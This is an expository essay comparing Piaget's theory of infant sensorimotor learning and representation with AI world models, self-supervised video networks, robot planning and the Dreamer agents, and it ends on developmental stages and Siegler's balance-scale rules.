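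In training, the network receives two frames of video, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. It sees the whole first frame, *f₁*, but only a random 10% of the small square patches that make up the second, *f₂*. It has to predict the rest, and the loss is the squared error in the pixels:

f̂₂ = pred(f₁, 10% of f₂)

L = ‖f̂₂ − f₂‖²

The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second frame mainly show how things have moved. In a test on other videos, revealing 1% of the patches cut the error by 65%, and revealing 10% cut it by about 90%.

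The researchers then extract information from the trained network by changing its input slightly and comparing the predictions. To find where a point has moved, they add a white dot to the first frame and look for it in the predicted second frame. To find the edges of an object, they shift one patch of it sideways and see which other pixels move with it in the prediction. To compare distances, they repeat the white-dot method on a pair of images from side-by-side cameras, because nearer points shift more between the two views. The network is called "zero-shot" because it receives no labelled examples of any of these tasks.

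The table compares the smaller version of the network, which has 170 million weights, with other systems. DINOv3 learns features from single images and V-JEPA 2 from video.

| Task | This network, child video | This network, 7,000 hours of varied video | DINOv3, child video | V-JEPA 2, child video | Best specialist trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following points | 61.6 | 71.3 | 34.9 | 21.5 | 62.5 |
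| Which point is farther away | 94.2 | 98.1 | 72.8 | 68.0 | 100 |
| Outlining objects | 49.6 | 52.2 | 48.4 | 37.3 | 62.2 |

The scores are percentages that measure, respectively, the share of points the system placed correctly, the share of pairs it ordered correctly, and how much its outlines overlapped with the true ones. Guessing would give 50% on the second task. The specialist for following points saw only two frames, as the other systems did.

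In another test, a hand moved one or two objects on a table, and the network had to predict the result from the first frame and the hand's new position. It scored close to 100% in almost every category, such as whether an object on top moves with the one below. But the standard is lenient, because a prediction counts as right if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. V-JEPA 2 did about as well when trained on its usual internet video, but worse when trained on the children's video.

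Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of recordings from a single child between the ages of nine and 30 months. It did about as well on most tasks, even when it received each clip only once and in order of the child's age, with shuffling limited to clips from the same day or a shorter period. It therefore did not suffer badly from catastrophic forgetting, although the child's surroundings changed as the child grew.

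Part of this success comes from how the researchers tested the network. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 had to find matching points by comparing features, because they do not predict pixels. When Aw and colleagues tested their own network in the same way, its scores fell to 52.6, 87.2 and 41.7, still well ahead on the first two tasks but behind DINOv3 on the third. The network also does not start with nothing, because the researchers themselves wrote the procedures for adding dots and shifting patches. They suggest that evolution may have given infants something equivalent.

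### How much action is hidden in the video

The network had no body, but its video came from cameras worn by children, who turned to look at whatever interested them, crawled closer, and held toys in front of their faces. It received the results of the children's choices, rather like the kitten in the basket.

Those choices may make the video easier to learn from. In 2018 Sven Bambach, Chen Yu and colleagues trained networks to recognise toys in images from head cameras worn by toddlers and parents as they played together. Networks trained on the toddlers' views did better than those trained on the parents' views, apparently because toddlers bring toys close and see them from more unusual angles. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes a more recent study by Yu's group of parents and toddlers reading picture books. A child's pointing did more than a parent's to reduce uncertainty about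 which picture a word referred to, and children learned words more efficiently when they led.

The Zero-shot World Model also learned well from about 670 hours of YouTube clips, so it does not depend on a child selecting the views. But people also chose where to point those cameras. A fairer comparison would train the same network on video recorded in the same homes by a camera that nobody was aiming, such as one attached to a pram.

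Aw and colleagues call their method of probing the network approximate causal inference, and they treat a shifted patch as a stand-in for an action. This is reasonable for many objects, but the network has learned what the rest of the picture usually looks like when a patch appears in a new place, which can differ from what happens when someone pushes the object. If a child always carried a spoon and a bowl together, shifting the spoon could lead the network to predict that the bowl moves too, for the same reason that the baby in the example was wrong about the red button. A learner that picked up the spoon would find out that the bowl stays where it is.

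### A million hours of watching and 62 hours of action

Controlling a robot requires predicting what its commands will do, which ordinary video does not show. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their model in two stages. The model first learned to predict the features of missing parts of videos, using more than a million hours of internet video and no information about actions. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This predictor learned to predict the features of the next image from the current image, the position of the robot's hand, and seven numbers describing the next movement (three for the change in position, three for the change in angle and one for the gripper).

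The model therefore trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. People operated the robot arm by remote control, so the model didn't choose any of the movements. The robot data also had no labels for what the operators were trying to do or whether they had succeeded.

The researchers give the model a picture of the goal. It chooses movements whose predicted features come closest to those of the picture, and plans again after each movement. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a network that learns to imitate people's commands.

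| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup to a place | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box to a place | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

With only 20 attempts per task, small differences mean little, but most of these are large. V-JEPA 2 also did better than Cosmos, a video-generating world model trained on 20 million hours of video. In one laboratory, Cosmos failed every attempt to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, and it took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. These systems differ in both design and training, so the comparisons do not show how much V-JEPA 2's million hours of video contributed.

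The model had considerable help. For the last two tasks, it received pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the goal. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model could not reliably infer which direction in the picture a command such as "10 centimetres forward" referred to. Infants also have to learn how their movements correspond to what they see, but they can do this by waving a hand and watching what happens.

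This two-stage training resembles what happened to the passive kittens, if they could see the drop but did not know how to step around it. They needed only two days of walking to catch up. But Hein and Held also found that kittens that had first ridden in the basket took longer to learn from walking than kittens that had always walked. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that riding is harmful because what the kitten sees changes without any consistent relation to its own movements. V-JEPA 2 cannot have this problem when it trains on internet video, because it makes no movements during that stage.

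### Inferring actions from video

Video rarely comes with a record of what anyone did, but a network can try to infer it. Latent-action models use two networks. One looks at two successive frames and produces a short code *u(t)*, and the other has to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code:

u(t) = inv(o(t), o(t+1))

ô(t+1) = pred(o(t), u(t))

The code has to be short, or the first network could copy the whole next frame into it. Genie, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, allowed only eight codes and learned from about 30,000 hours of platform-game video. Each code came to have a fairly consistent effect, such as moving the character to the right or making it jump, so people could play the scenes that Genie generated. Other models, including LAPO and LAPA, use such codes to learn behaviour from video, then use a smaller amount of labelled data to connect the codes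 to real commands.

A latent action is whatever best explains the change between two frames, which may have nothing to do with anyone's action. Suppose a code can take only two values, and a video shows a hand that moves left or right while a lamp flickers behind it. If the movement changes 20 pixels and the lamp changes 500, the network will reduce its error most by using the code to represent the lamp. The method also has the same problem as the red button example. A network that correctly inferred each of the brother's presses would still learn that the lights usually flashed after them.

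Dupoux and colleagues say that latent actions reduce robots' need for remote-control data but do not eliminate it. A code might mean "the hand closes", but the robot must still learn which motor commands close its own hand.

### Discovering operations from before and after

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of whether a learning program can discover how a world works from observation alone. The world is a 15-by-15 grid of squares containing coloured shapes. A hidden program changes the grid in one or more steps, such as moving a shape up and then rotating it, and the learner sees only the grid before and after. Nobody tells the learner what the steps are, how many there were, or which before-and-after pairs share the same rule.

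The test has eight levels, with longer programs at the higher ones. At each level, the learner can study 250,000 pairs before solving new problems. Each problem has two to five pairs that follow the same rule and one new grid to complete. The learner moves up if it gets at least 80% of the problems exactly right, and it can skip a level's training if it passes without it.

Baek and colleagues compared seven systems, and none got past the second level. Only NEO, which learns a set of basic operations and combines them, reached it, and only when the grid contained a single shape. Two language models that had not studied the pairs failed the first level. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol also failed it, solving between 51% and 64% of the problems.

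Two of the systems, one with continuous codes and one with discrete codes, use a single code for the whole change, as latent-action models do. On problems with one shape and one step, the continuous version reproduced all the example pairs but then got the new grid wrong 23.5% of the time. The discrete version did so 8.5% of the time, and NEO did so 2.4% of the time. When there were two shapes, NEO often made the right change to the wrong shape.

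Longer programs were harder partly because the systems could not break a change into steps. In some cases where a system had failed, Baek and colleagues also gave it the intermediate grids, and it then inferred each step correctly. A solver that was given the basic operations, and only had to learn to combine them, passed all eight levels of the simplest version.

A learner that acts gets some of this help automatically, because it knows which step it took and can see the result before taking another. Drescher's simulated infant began with a list of ten actions, so it never had to discover that a complicated change consisted of a grasp followed by a movement. But Baek and colleagues did not test a learner that could act on the grids, so their results show that these systems learn poorly by watching, not that acting would have solved the problem. The grids are also far simpler than anything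 an infant sees.

### Helpful, necessary or part of knowing

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years and now runs a company that builds world models, places the most emphasis on learning by watching. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. Much of this data is repetitive because one moment looks much like the next. The argument compares video with text, so it does not show that a child who only watched would learn as much as one who also acted.

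LeCun does not think watching is enough for everything. With Dupoux and Malik, he proposes a design with one system that learns from observation, another that learns from action, and a third that decides when to use each. The observation system supplies compact features and predictions, so the action system has fewer possibilities to try, and acting in turn produces better data, including results from experiments that reveal causes. Nobody has built the whole design. They call it a blueprint and propose to fix the third system's rules in advance, as evolution might have done, so much of the difficulty remains in working out those rules.

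Bermejo and colleagues distinguish the claims that a learner's own actions help it learn, that they are necessary for learning, and that they are part of what perceiving is. Enactivists hold the third view, that to see a cup as solid and round is to know how its appearance would change if one moved around it or picked it up. Bermejo and colleagues add that an activity sets the standard for success, since a learner that isn't trying to do something can't tell whether its perception is good enough.

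The network that learned from children's cameras is strong evidence against the claim that all perceptual learning requires the learner to act. It is weaker evidence against enactivists, who can reply that the network doesn't see and only produces answers that people find useful. No benchmark score could refute that reply, so their view is hard to test.

To assess the claim that action is necessary, it helps to distinguish a learner's control over the movements from its access to a record of them.

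| Learner | Chooses the movements | Has a record of them |
|---|---|---|
| Kitten that walks | Yes | Yes |
| Kitten in the basket | Only of its head | Only of its head |
| Zero-shot World Model | No | No |
| Latent-action model | No | Infers them |
| V-JEPA 2 with robot data | No | Yes |
| Robot dog in the Playground experiment | Yes | Yes |

V-JEPA 2 needed a record of movements before it could control a robot arm, but it did not need to choose those movements itself. The proof about symmetries described earlier also requires recorded actions but does not require the learner to act. Control still matters because it lets a learner look for what it doesn't yet know, as it does when rewarded for curiosity, and test what caused something when a recording leaves that unclear.

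Piaget counted looking as an action. A baby who turns towards a kettle to find the source of a noise is already applying a schema, whether or not the baby can reach the kettle. If looking is an action, no infant has ever learned without acting, so studies of infants cannot settle whether such learning is possible. Experiments with neural networks can, because an engineer can train one network with the record of a child's head movements and another without it, then compare what they learn.

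## From action to thought: representation, imagination and planning

Piaget believed that thinking grows out of acting. He wrote that towards the end of their second year, children start to work out what to do before they move, and he regarded this as action carried out inwardly. Planning programs do something that looks similar when they try out actions in a world model before taking any.

### Lucienne and the matchbox

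Lucienne was sixteen months old when Piaget hid a watch chain in a matchbox. She already knew how to get it out by tipping the box over or, if the box was open wide enough, by pulling the chain out with a finger. Piaget then left a slit only three millimetres wide. Lucienne had not seen him do this and did not know how a matchbox slides open. She tried to get the chain out with her finger and failed. Then she stopped, looked closely at the slit, and opened and shut her mouth several times, wider each time. Immediately afterwards, she put her finger in the slit, pulled it wider and took the chain.

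Infants in the fifth substage solve such problems by groping, which means varying their actions until something works. Lucienne groped only once. Piaget concluded that she did the rest in thought, with the help of her mouth. She wanted the slit to be wider but had no words for this and probably no clear image of it, so she used her mouth to stand for the slit. *Piaget's theory of childhood development* (Lewis and Carpendale, 2023) describes a similar case. When one of Piaget's daughters bumped a toy pram into a wall, she paused, walked around the pram and pushed it from the other side instead of backing away awkwardly.

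Both stories depend on what the child did during a pause, which nobody can see. Lucienne might have been lucky on her second attempt. Piaget had somewhat better evidence from a test he repeated many times. He closed his hand around a small pencil and moved the hand under a beret, a handkerchief and finally a jacket, where he left the pencil. Jacqueline reached straight under the jacket without first looking in his hand, where she had last seen the pencil. Piaget believed she must have kept the pencil in mind and mentally followed its movements. But she would also have succeeded by always searching the last place his hand had been.

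### How imitation turns into thought

Piaget thought that the ability to call absent things to mind develops from imitation. Ginsburg and Opper (2016), in *The Years 2 through 11*, describe how Jacqueline, at fifteen months, caught the long feet of a toy clown in the neck of her dress. She freed them and tried to put them back but couldn't. She then bent her forefinger into the shape of the clown's feet, moved it along the same path, hooked it in her dress and pulled. Lucienne, after seeing that her father's bicycle could roll back and forth, swayed back and forth at about the same speed.

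In both cases a child used her own body to stand for a thing. Piaget thought that such movements gradually shrink until an observer can no longer see them, and that these movements, or the sensations they produce, are the first mental symbols. He explained visual images in the same way, as activities rather than stored pictures. To see a table, people move their eyes along its edges and adjust them to its distance, and to picture it later, they repeat this activity in a shortened form.

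Once children have such symbols, they can imitate after a delay, as Jacqueline did with the visiting boy's tantrum. They can also pretend. At fifteen months, Jacqueline picked up a cloth with a fringe like her pillow's, lay down with it, sucked her thumb and blinked, laughing hard. Her laughter suggests she knew the cloth was not her pillow. Piaget did not think that words explain these abilities. Jacqueline reproduced the tantrum accurately at an age when she could hardly have described it.

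Piaget set out this account in 1945, in the last book of what the Centre Jean Piaget calls his "baby trilogy" (*La formation du symbole chez l'enfant*, 2024). The account's claim about tiny movements is wrong if taken literally. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse his muscles completely with curare while they kept him breathing. He stayed conscious throughout and could later report what they had said and done, so people can think without moving any muscles. Piaget's idea could still be right if the brain can prepare a movement without signalling the muscles to make it. Brain scans offer some support, because imagining a movement activates many of the same areas as making it.

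Piaget also considered images less important than the ability to transform them. In his lecture on genetic epistemology, he separated the "figurative" side of thought, which imitates states, from the "operative" side, which deals with how one state becomes another. An image of a wide slit would not have helped Lucienne unless she also expected pulling to widen it. Similarly, a world model's encoder represents states, and its predictor models how they change.

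### Delayed imitation at nine months

The strongest evidence against Piaget's timetable comes from the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff. In 1988 he showed nine-month-olds three simple actions with unfamiliar objects, such as shaking a plastic egg that rattled and pressing a button that made a box beep. The infants could watch but not touch the objects. Given the objects 24 hours later, they performed the actions more often than infants who had not seen them performed, and about as often as infants tested without a delay. In another study that year, 14-month-olds saw an adult touch a panel with his forehead to light it up. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same, while none of the infants who had not seen the action did. Rachel Barr and colleagues reported in 1996 that even six-month-olds could copy actions they had seen performed with a puppet a day earlier.

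A follower of Piaget can reply that the objects reminded the infants of what they had seen. Recognising an egg and remembering that it rattles is easier than calling it to mind when it is out of sight. But this reply also weakens Piaget's own evidence, because Jacqueline was standing in her playpen when she imitated the boy who had been in his. A follower can also argue that nine-month-olds can already shake and press things, so they had to learn only which action went with which object. This does not explain the 14-month-olds, who had presumably never used their foreheads to turn on a light.

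Jean Mandler went further and argued that infants form concepts from early on, alongside their sensorimotor schemas rather than after them. In 1993 Mandler and Laraine McDonough gave infants aged 9 and 11 months a series of toy birds to handle and then a toy aeroplane. Although the birds had outstretched wings and looked much like the aeroplane, the infants examined the aeroplane longer than they examined a new bird. In a later experiment, infants of the same ages watched an adult give a toy dog a drink. They then tended to give drinks to other animals but not to vehicles.

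These results are weaker evidence about representation in Piaget's sense, because the toys were in front of the infants. To tell birds from aeroplanes, infants need only notice some difference, such as the toy birds' eyes and beaks. Infants' choice of which toys to give a drink suggests that they know something about animals beyond their appearance, but it does not show that they think about animals when none are present.

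Meltzoff's work suggests that recall begins much earlier than Piaget's date of 18 months. It is weaker evidence against his idea that recall grows out of imitation, since nine-month-olds have already had months of practice at acting on the world. But if infants can recall events at six or nine months, this ability cannot depend on the experimentation of the fifth substage, which usually begins at about 12 months.

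### How a world model plans

A planning program repeats five steps:

1. Encode the latest observation as a latent state.
2. Propose several sequences of actions.
3. Use the predictor to work out where each sequence would lead, feeding each predicted state back in with the next action. Engineers call this a rollout.
4. Score each rollout by how close its states are to the goal.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then observe again and return to step 1.

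If ẑ(t) is the encoded present state, the plan is *H* actions long and *c* is the cost of a state, such as its distance from the goal, the program looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost *J*:

ẑ(t+k+1) = pred(ẑ(t+k), a(t+k)), for k = 0, 1, …, H − 1

J = c(ẑ(t+1)) + c(ẑ(t+2)) + … + c(ẑ(t+H))

Suppose a robot has to bring a toy to its body. Its hand is at position 0, next to its body, and the toy is at position 1, 10 centimetres away. At each step, the hand can move one position out or in. The robot's learned model predicts that when the hand is at the toy, the toy moves with it. The robot scores each state by the toy's distance from its body, and a lower score is better. If it plans two steps ahead, it has four plans to compare.

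| Plan | Predicted hand and toy after step 1 | Predicted hand and toy after step 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, out | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Out, in | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| In, out | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| In, in | −1, 1 | −2, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A robot that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to reach out, because the toy is equally far away after either action. A robot that looks two steps ahead chooses "out, in" and moves its hand out. If it knocks the toy to position 2, it sees this and plans again. The best plan is still "out, in", so it reaches further. If it had carried out the rest of its first plan, it would have pulled back an empty hand.

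In practice, planners cannot compare every sequence of actions, because ten possible actions over 15 steps give 10¹⁵ sequences. Many planners try a few hundred sequences at random, keep the best, and try new ones that resemble those. Planners also cannot look very far ahead. *A talk on world models* compares this to replaying a chess game in one's head, where a few moves are clear but twenty are mostly guesswork. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right and errors are never corrected, all 20 steps of a prediction will be right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

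Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes this kind of planning from using a world model to generate experience for training a policy, a network that chooses actions directly. In the second case, the imagining happens during training, so when the policy encounters a matchbox, it acts without comparing alternatives. Only planning resembles what Piaget thought Lucienne did.

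### From Craik to Dreamer

The idea of planning with an internal model is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how AI researchers took up the idea. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU could answer questions about blocks on a table using a hand-written model of them. Such models did not scale to realistic settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them and argued that "the world is its own best model."

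In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described how neural networks could learn such a model. One network, the controller, chose actions, and a second learned to predict what would follow, including signals of pain or pleasure. Gradient descent could work backwards through the second network to calculate how a different action would have reduced the predicted pain, so the controller could improve without trying that action in reality.

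*World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, made the idea widely known. In one experiment, a program had to dodge fireballs in a video game. Its world model learned from recordings of random play, and a small controller then trained entirely inside that model. The model drew its predictions at random, and the researchers could adjust how random they were. They measured how many time steps the controller survived.

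| Randomness of the model | Survival inside the model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |

In the least random model, the monsters hardly ever fired, so the controller did not learn to dodge. More randomness made the model harder to survive in, and the controller trained there did better in the real game. Learned models still tend to make tasks look easier than they are. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tries to diagnose and repair robot world models that are insensitive to failure.

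Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the approach into a series of programs. PlaNet, from 2019, planned by comparing rollouts. Dreamer, from later that year, instead trained a policy on imagined experience. Its third version, published in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Collecting diamonds requires a long series of steps, such as cutting wood, making tools and mining iron. On the podcast TalkRL, the developers explain that these versions of Dreamer trained their policies only inside the model, but kept acting in the environment to collect new data and "patch holes" in the model.

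Dreamer 4 dropped that last step (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It was trained on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft and never played the game during training. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally to improve on them by practising inside its world model. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The best comparison program, which started from a large model trained on images and text but only imitated the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 rarely found a diamond, but doing so takes experienced players about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

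A person could also play inside the world model and complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and the objects in a player's inventory sometimes changed. In another test, the researchers gave the model all the video but only 100 hours of the players' commands. It predicted the effects of commands nearly as well as a model given all the commands.

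Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, a variant of Dreamer that learns its world model without reconstructing images. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses an earlier version of Dreamer to help robots learn new tasks in imagination and rehearse old ones so they don't forget them.

Very little of this work cites Piaget. Zhu connects world models with control engineering, signal processing and reinforcement learning. *DreamFormer* (2026), a paper on robots, begins its references with Craik, followed by Ha and Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber did discuss Piaget in 2010, comparing assimilation to compressing data and accommodation to finding a better way to compress it. But he added that Piaget's ideas were too informal to program, and he had already been working on world models for 20 years.

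### Imagining before acting

Piaget's children acted for well over a year before they began to think ahead. DreamerV3 begins to train on imagined experience almost as soon as it has any real experience to learn from, and Dreamer 4 trained in imagination before it had taken any action in the game. Both programs have a built-in ability to run a model forward, and training makes that model's predictions more accurate.

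The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because imagination is of little use while the model is poor. If each predicted step is right 60% of the time, a three-step plan works only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time, compared with about 86% if each step is right 95% of the time. Someone who watched only the program's behaviour might see groping early in training and apparent foresight later, and conclude that a new ability had appeared. Infants, too, could be able to imagine a little from early on but predict badly. If so, the sixth substage might mark the point at which their predictions become good enough to act on.

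Piaget did not think that children could suddenly solve every problem in their heads. In the conclusion to his book on how infants construct reality, he cites André Rey's studies of children aged three to eight, who fell back into earlier mistakes when practical problems became complicated. Some thought, for example, that a stick could pull an object closer merely by touching it. An AI planner with a poor world model makes similar mistakes.

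A more important difference is that Lucienne seems to have used her mouth to stand for the slit in the box, even though opening her mouth did nothing to the box. A planner's latent state is trained to encode the slit, so the program doesn't have to use another object to represent it. Planners also don't usually pretend. Jacqueline treated a cloth as a pillow while knowing that it wasn't one, whereas a program that treated a cloth as a pillow would have made a wrong prediction.

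### Copies and expectations

Piaget objected to the copy theory of knowledge because nobody could ever check the copy. Lewis and Carpendale point out that this objection holds whether the copies are learned or innate, so it applies to Piaget's nativist critics as much as to those who think knowledge comes in through the senses. Piaget proposed instead that children learn to anticipate what will happen when they act. Seeing a hammer, for instance, partly means expecting that one can grasp it and hit things with it.

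World models learn by testing their predictions, which is how Piaget thought children avoid the problem of checking a copy against the original. A world model that predicts the results of actions is therefore closer to a set of expectations than to a copy, although it can look like a copy, especially when it generates its predictions as video. Models trained on video without actions fit his account less well, because they learn what usually happens next and not what they could do.

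The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard developed Piaget's objection into a theory called interactivism. He argues that a state inside a system does not represent something just because the two vary together. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they do not represent that age to the tree. Similarly, an engineer might find that one of a network's features tracks the position of a cup. The engineer can compare the feature with the cup, but the network has only the feature, so it could not detect an error from the feature alone.

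According to Bickhard, representation begins when a system anticipates how an interaction will go. A frog that sees a small dark speck anticipates that it can flick out its tongue and eat. If the speck is a pebble, the anticipation is false, and the frog can detect this without comparing its idea of a fly with a real one. Knowledge of an object such as a toy block is then a web of anticipations about what would happen if one turned, dropped or looked at it. Bickhard took this account of objects largely from Piaget.

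A world model meets part of Bickhard's requirement, because its predictions about actions can be wrong and the training program measures the error. But most networks stop learning from their errors once training ends. Bickhard also holds that errors must matter to the system itself, as they do to a frog that will starve if it keeps eating pebbles. A network with bad predictions keeps running the same way unless a person intervenes.

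Defenders of the representational view reply that a system's expectations can be right in many new situations only if something inside it has the same structure as the world. Craik made this argument using Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and wheels. Its parts are related in the same way as the forces that produce tides, though it looks nothing like the sea. Zhu similarly writes that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that are relevant to its purpose.

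Piaget could have accepted much of this, since he called the models that make up knowledge "more or less isomorphic" to the transformations of reality, meaning that they share the same structure. The remaining disagreement is about whether something is a representation because it shares that structure, as Craik held, or because the system uses it to anticipate, as Bickhard argues. Researchers would have trouble telling these accounts apart in a program that plans well, because such a program both shares the structure and uses it to anticipate.

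### A world model in every capable agent

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model, because anyone can work out how its environment behaves just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it chooses to do.

For example, suppose a bell rings 70% of the time when a robot pulls a string. An observer who doesn't know this gives the robot a choice. It can raise its left hand and then try to get at most six rings from ten pulls, or raise its right hand and then try to get more than six. Getting more than six has a probability of about 65%, so a robot that always makes the best choice raises its right hand. The observer then changes the limit to seven. Getting at most seven has a probability of about 62%, so the robot now raises its left hand. From the switch between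 six and seven, the observer can infer that the bell rings on about seven pulls in ten. The observer never had to watch the robot pull the string, so this information must have been in the way the robot chooses.

The theorem covers agents that are good but not perfect. Let *p* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a certain other state, and let p̂ be the observer's estimate. The agent can achieve goals with up to *n* parts, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then

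|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with a probability of 0.7, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Parts in the longest goals (*n*) | Agent with 90% of the best possible success | Agent with 10% of the best possible success |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that can pursue goals requiring very many steps must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover such a model from an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Brooks's view may therefore still hold in simple cases, and a robot insect that only reacts to what is in front of it may not need a model.

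The theorem makes several assumptions:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and its rules do not change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent always sees exactly which state it is in;
- the agent never chooses at random;
- its success rate holds for every goal up to the given length, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose at random and cannot see everything, and showed that agents capable of fewer kinds of goal also contain a model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals.

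An agent can perform well on one kind of task without satisfying these conditions. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan without having learned a coherent map. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed. This does not contradict the theorem, because a model that can't route around closed streets is not a general navigator.

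Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A toddler who could reliably achieve long series of goals would therefore have a world model in their sense, whether or not the toddler ever pictured anything absent. The theorem cannot establish when children reach the sixth substage or whether machines have representation as Piaget defined it. It recovers the probability that each action will have each result, which is much closer to Piaget's idea of knowledge than to a copy of the world.

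It also starts with a fixed set of states. Piaget's harder question was how infants come to divide their experience into states, so that they can distinguish a toy under a cloth from a toy that is gone, even though the two situations look the same.

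## Stages and the order in which abilities appear

Piaget thought that infants must learn to divide their experience into lasting objects before they can reason about numbers, weights or other people's points of view. He described four stages of development. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants know the world through what they do. In the preoperational stage, until about seven, children use words and images but do not reason systematically. In the concrete operational stage, until about eleven, they reason logically about things they can see and handle. In the formal operational stage, they can also reason about hypotheses.

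### What Piaget meant by a stage

Piaget's theory makes three main claims about these stages:

- Children go through them in the same order, though at different ages.
- Each stage builds on the abilities of the previous one and includes them.
- The abilities of a stage share a common structure, so a child who has that structure should be able to use it on every task that requires it.

The evidence for a fixed order is fairly good, but some of it is trivial, since a child who can follow a toy through two hidden moves can also follow it through one. In 1975 Ina Uzgiris and J. McVicker Hunt published tests based on Piaget's observations of infants, with separate scales for object permanence, imitation and other abilities. Infants mostly passed the steps of each scale in the expected order, but an infant who was ahead on one scale was often not ahead on another.

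This unevenness is a bigger problem for the claim about a common structure, and it continues after infancy. If an adult rolls a ball of clay into a sausage, children of six or seven usually know that the amount of clay is still the same. Most do not recognize that its weight is unchanged until nine or ten, or its volume until eleven or twelve, although the reasoning seems identical. Piaget called such a delay a *décalage*, French for a gap or time lag, but the term does not explain why it occurs. Something other than the shared structure must determine when a child can use that structure.

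Neo-Piagetian psychologists tried to explain when abilities appear by how much a child can keep in mind. Juan Pascual-Leone proposed that a three-year-old can handle one unit of information at a time and gains another every two years, reaching seven units at fifteen. A task that requires four units would be too hard until about age nine. Robbie Case thought practised operations take up less memory, so a child who counts quickly can remember more numbers while counting. He also thought children build separate mental structures for quantities, space and social life, which would explain why they progress unevenly.

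These theories help explain décalage, but they depend on counting the units in a task. Graeme Halford objected that people can represent the same problem in different ways. A count is convincing only if the researcher makes it before finding out at what age children pass the task.

### How gradual learning can look like a stage

Children's answers about a balance scale seem to change in sudden steps. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler showed children a scale with pegs at equal distances on each side of the centre, put metal discs on the pegs, and asked which side would fall. Siegler described four rules:

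1. Compare only the number of discs.
2. Compare the discs and, if they are equal, compare their distances from the centre.
3. Always consider both, but guess if one side has more discs and the other has them farther out.
4. Multiply discs by distance on each side and compare the results.

| Left side | Right side | Correct answer | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
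| 2 discs on peg 2 | 2 discs on peg 4 | Right (4 against 8) | Balance | Right | Right | Right |
| 5 discs on peg 3 | 2 discs on peg 4 | Left (15 against 8) | Left | Left | Guess | Left |
| 3 discs on peg 2 | 2 discs on peg 4 | Right (6 against 8) | Left | Left | Guess | Right |

Most five-year-olds used Rule 1. Older children moved on to Rules 2 and 3, and few people used Rule 4 even at seventeen. Siegler also confirmed the odd prediction that children get worse at problems like the second one when they start to consider distance.

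In 1989 McClelland trained a neural network on this task. The training data included many examples in which the discs on both sides were equally far from the centre, because McClelland assumed that children have more experience with differences in weight than in distance. The network went through Rules 1, 2 and 3 in order, with long periods of little change and short periods of rapid change, although it learned by gradient descent throughout.

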